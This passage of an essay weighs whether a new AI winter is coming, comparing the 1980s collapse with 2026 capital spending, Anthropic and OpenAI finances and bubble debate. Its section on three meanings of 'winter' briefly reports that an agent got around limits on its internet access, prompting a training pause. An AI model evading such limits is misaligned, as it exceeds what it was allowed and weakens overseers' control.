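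The argument rests on very few cases. The late 1980s are the only clear winter of AI as a whole, and Haigh blames that one on "an exploding bubble of hype". The formula used earlier for changes of architecture, applied to one winter in 70 years, gives about a 10% chance of another starting within five years. But that estimate treats 2026 as an ordinary year, when it falls during a boom. Counting booms instead of years leaves only one completed case, because the expert-systems boom ended in a winter and the deep-learning boom hasn't ended yet.

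A better guide is whether the conditions behind the 1980s collapse have returned. The field then had few sponsors and had promised results by specific dates. Its products cost too much to maintain, and cheaper alternatives to its specialized hardware appeared.

### A few very large sponsors

In 1987 a single new office head at DARPA could severely cut American AI funding. Funding is still concentrated, though most of it now comes from a few companies. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) lists what the four largest spenders plan to invest this year, mostly in data centres and their chips.

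| Company | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of 30 October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

The four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) includes a fifth company and puts the year's total at up to $828 billion. Microsoft lowered its plan by $5 billion in October, but only because other firms were late in delivering capacity. *Big Tech Capex Scorecard* (Asianet Newsable, 2026) quotes Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, as saying that spending in 2027 will be "meaningfully more".

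These sponsors have profitable businesses outside AI, unlike specialist makers of Lisp machines such as Symbolics. But the spending is starting to strain their finances. Amazon spent $7.6 billion more cash than it generated in the third quarter, whereas a year earlier it had a surplus of $14.8 billion. According to The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026), growth has slowed in Google's advertising and Amazon's online shop, and the big technology companies are borrowing on an unprecedented scale. Alphabet, Google's owner, lost nearly $500 billion of market value in one day at the end of October.

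The sponsors also depend on one another. Anthropic's initial public offering in November, worth $81 billion, was the largest on record. Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) describes a separate deal in which seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of its shares. Google and Nvidia, which both sell the kind of computing Anthropic needs, bought $10 billion each. If Anthropic's growth disappointed, it would order less from its suppliers, who would have less income and less reason to invest in it. Having more than one sponsor gives little protection when they are all likely to cut back at once.

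### What the developers earn

Anthropic's figures are the most reliable, because it had to file accounts with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) gives the numbers from the company's 2 November filing. OpenAI is privately held, and its quarterly results come from reporters' unnamed sources, as in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

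| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic (company filing) | OpenAI (press reports) |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.96 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | 47% | nearly 50% |
| Operating loss | $0.57 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Spending commitments, mostly for computing | $895 billion | about $750 billion by the end of the decade |

The two companies have counted revenue differently in the past, so the first row is only a rough comparison. Anthropic also reported a much larger net loss, $23.3 billion, but most of its net losses this year came from changes in the book value of notes that convert into shares, which have little to do with how its business is performing.

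Annualised figures are less reliable. On 29 September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, later said on the record that the company had ended that month with close to $50 billion. Her figure fits the quarterly result much better. If revenue grew steadily by 50% a quarter and came to $10 billion from July to September, September revenue was about $3.8 billion, or $46 billion a year. At a rate of $70 billion a year, September would have accounted for 58% of the quarter's revenue. The two figures may also measure different things. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, notes that such annualised figures follow no accounting standard and that a company can calculate one from a single day's sales.

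The newest figure comes from Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report from early December. Its unnamed sources say that annualised revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below OpenAI's internal outlook. They attribute the shortfall largely to the lukewarm reception of its latest model, GPT-6.2. OpenAI replied publicly that it is still in the "very early stages" of realising the technology's economic potential.

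Two flat months matter more here than they would in most businesses because the companies' commitments, in the last row of the table, are so large relative to their revenue. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would need about 13 years of revenue to cover its commitments, and OpenAI would need 15 years at $50 billion a year. Both have evidently planned for enormous growth. Anthropic may well get it, since even its third-quarter growth of 47% would multiply revenue by 4.7 if sustained for a year. But that growth was down from more than 140% in the previous quarter. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also went from an operating profit back to a loss, and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) connects the loss with computing it bought at short notice.

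### What customers get for the money

In the year to September, more than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in revenue, up from about 950 a year earlier. In the 1980s, by contrast, much of companies' AI spending went to their own experimental departments.

Use is also spreading in the wider economy, though not nearly as fast as Anthropic's sales are growing. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to responses to a US Census Bureau question that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok discussed in August 2026. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, from the same month, found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks), up from 27% a year earlier. But the share reporting any effect on operating earnings stayed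 at 37%. Even a tiny effect would count, so this is the best evidence here for the pessimists. Firms may just need time to reorganise their work, but that explanation would be less convincing if the share were still 37% in 2028.

Expert systems lost customers partly because each buyer had to write and maintain its own rules. The developer of a language model maintains one model and sells it to everyone, but customers pay to run it, and that cost grows with use. *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble* (Landymore, 2026) describes companies that have set tighter limits on spending or mixed in cheaper Chinese models, and repeats a report that one firm spent $500 million on Claude in a single month. OpenAI has cut its prices aggressively. Lower prices make customers less likely to give up on the technology, but they also make it harder for developers to pay for the computing they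 have ordered.

The cheaper alternatives to a leading model are mostly other AI models. In late 2026, Google's Neon and Amazon's open model Ergo were well received, while GPT-6.2 was not. This kind of competition can ruin a company without harming the field. A closer parallel to the collapse of the Lisp machine would be a much cheaper replacement for the specialised chips that fill the new data centres. It would badly hurt Nvidia and anyone who had borrowed to buy its chips, but researchers would benefit.

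### Promises with dates

Strategic Computing promised Congress a self-driving vehicle but had given up on it by the end of 1987. Haigh's 2024 essay *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* records comparable promises from the present boom. Sam Altman of OpenAI expected artificial general intelligence in four or five years, and Elon Musk expected it in one or two, a period that has nearly ended. Musk's company SpaceX has also told investors that it will earn $1 trillion a year before the end of the decade.

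Missing a predicted date for general intelligence has rarely had serious consequences, partly because people can argue about the definition. Missing a financial deadline is harder to excuse. OpenAI's supplier contracts specify amounts and due dates, and lenders notice a missed payment at once. In this respect the present boom is probably more exposed than the boom of the 1980s, when the most ambitious promises were technical and a government agency could quietly move on to other goals.

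### Whether it is a bubble

In a bubble, investors pay much more for assets than the assets' future earnings will justify. Gary Gensler, an MIT economist and former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, said in November that AI was "already a bubble", and pointed to the huge sums going into infrastructure. In *bubbel trubbel* (Krugman, 2026), a discussion published the same month, the economist Jared Bernstein called it "probably a bubble", though he also expected AI to raise productivity significantly, perhaps even transform it. Paul Krugman was "surprisingly uncertain".

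The other side has fewer disinterested advocates. Jassy told analysts that Amazon has a "clear line of sight to attractive financial returns", with some support from sales at its cloud business, which grew by 39% to $46 billion in the third quarter. But he would have found it hard to say anything else while Amazon was spending $220 billion. The investors who bought Anthropic's shares at $83 in November were under no such pressure, and they bet that its earnings would justify the price even though the market was falling. By early December the shares were trading 45% higher. That is a decent sign of confidence in one company, but dot-com shares also rose sharply before they fell.

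*Is the AI bubble deflating, or bursting?* (2026) reports that by 1 December an index of semiconductor companies had fallen 45% from its peak, Nvidia nearly 40%, and Oracle, which builds data centres for AI, 70%. It also describes a study of 170 years of articles in *The Economist*, which estimated a probability of up to 97% that American shares were in a bubble at the end of September. But an index built from such articles partly measures journalists' nervousness, since the study found that the articles implied, on average, a 20% chance of a major crash within six months, when the true frequency was about 5.7%.

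Haigh's essay separates the fate of investors from that of the technology. His table of differences shows that AI has moved from government funding to investors, from universities to companies, and from rare use outside the laboratory to wide use on the platforms of big technology firms. The hype and the demand for the fastest computers have stayed the same. He concludes that investors "will surely be disappointed" even if generative AI lives up to its promises. Railways transformed the United States, but European investors paid for far too many of them, and J. P. Morgan bought up the struggling lines cheaply. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, was briefly the world's most valuable company in March 2000. Its sales and profits are higher now than they were then, but it is not among the 50 most valuable companies.

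Haigh also doubted the technology. He wrote six variations of the Monty Hall problem, a game-show puzzle about choosing between doors, in which switching doors no longer helped, and ChatGPT recommended switching every time. That part of the essay is out of date because training for reasoning has since greatly improved models, but his argument about investors doesn't depend on it.

### Three things people might call a winter

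Falling share prices make it likely that somebody will soon announce a winter. The word could refer to a fall in investment, a stall in what AI systems can do, or a deliberate slowdown for safety. Only a fall in investment comes close to the definition used here, and it would count only if interest in AI also fell and both stayed low.

Investment can fall while capabilities keep rising. If several companies sell equally good models, competition can push prices so low that none of them earns back its costs. Some companies can keep going for a while after investors lose patience. OpenAI says it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September. Reporters put its cash burn for 2026 at $45 billion. At that rate it could last almost three years without raising more money, although its commitments imply that the rate will rise.

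A stall in capabilities might not end investment either, at least at first. Companies could keep selling existing models to the many firms that don't use them yet, or spend more to try to overcome the stall. A single weak product is poor evidence of a stall, because rival models may be doing well, as they were when OpenAI's revenue flattened in October and November.

In a deliberate slowdown, developers hold back systems that might be too capable to control. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week summer pause in reinforcement learning meant for deployment. The Press Trust of India reported that the company also paused training of its most capable models in September, after an agent got around limits on its internet access. Neither pause resulted from a lack of money or progress. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down that same month.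 *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) notes that the company's prospectus repeated some of his concerns, including that its models might advance faster than its ability to make them safe. Investors still bought $81 billion of its shares.

A pause, a stall in research and a fall in investment can cause one another. A pause of a year or two would leave developers paying for idle data centres, and could easily cause investment to fall. The three can also look alike to outsiders. If laboratories stopped releasing their best models, public benchmark scores would level off, just as they would if research had stalled. Telling a pause from a stall would require knowing what the companies had trained but not released.

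### What a fall in funding would do to the next architecture

Another winter would probably delay new architectures. A new design's advantage may show only in large experiments, as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM apparently grew with compute. A company short of cash would probably cancel its riskiest large experiments first and spend its remaining money on the transformers its customers already pay for. Start-ups with unusual designs would be in the most danger because they have no customers.

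On the other hand, a company that can no longer double its computing every year has more reason to try a design that needs half as much. Computing might also be cheaper after a crash, because bankrupt owners would still have data centres to rent out. If a laboratory's budget fell by half and the price of computing fell by two-thirds, the laboratory could run one and a half times as many experiments. The cheap computing wouldn't last as long as the cheap railways did, since chips become obsolete much sooner than track. It would also favour designs that suit the chips already installed, so the transformer's successor might resemble it more closely than if the boom had continued.

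The 1990s offer some support for both views. Haigh describes how the field reorganised around probabilistic methods and large data sets during that winter, and the LSTM appeared in the middle of it, in 1997. The collapse of expert systems presumably made it easier for students to choose something else. But it can't fully explain the shift, because IBM had started its statistical work on speech in the 1970s, well before the money ran out.

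Researchers kept inventing new designs in the 1990s, but those designs weren't proven at scale until later. Convolutional networks, for example, had to wait until 2012 for fast enough chips and enough photographs. This time the chips and the data already exist. If investment fell sharply in 2027, researchers would probably go on publishing new designs at nearly the old rate, but they would have to wait for someone willing to pay for a very large test of one of them.
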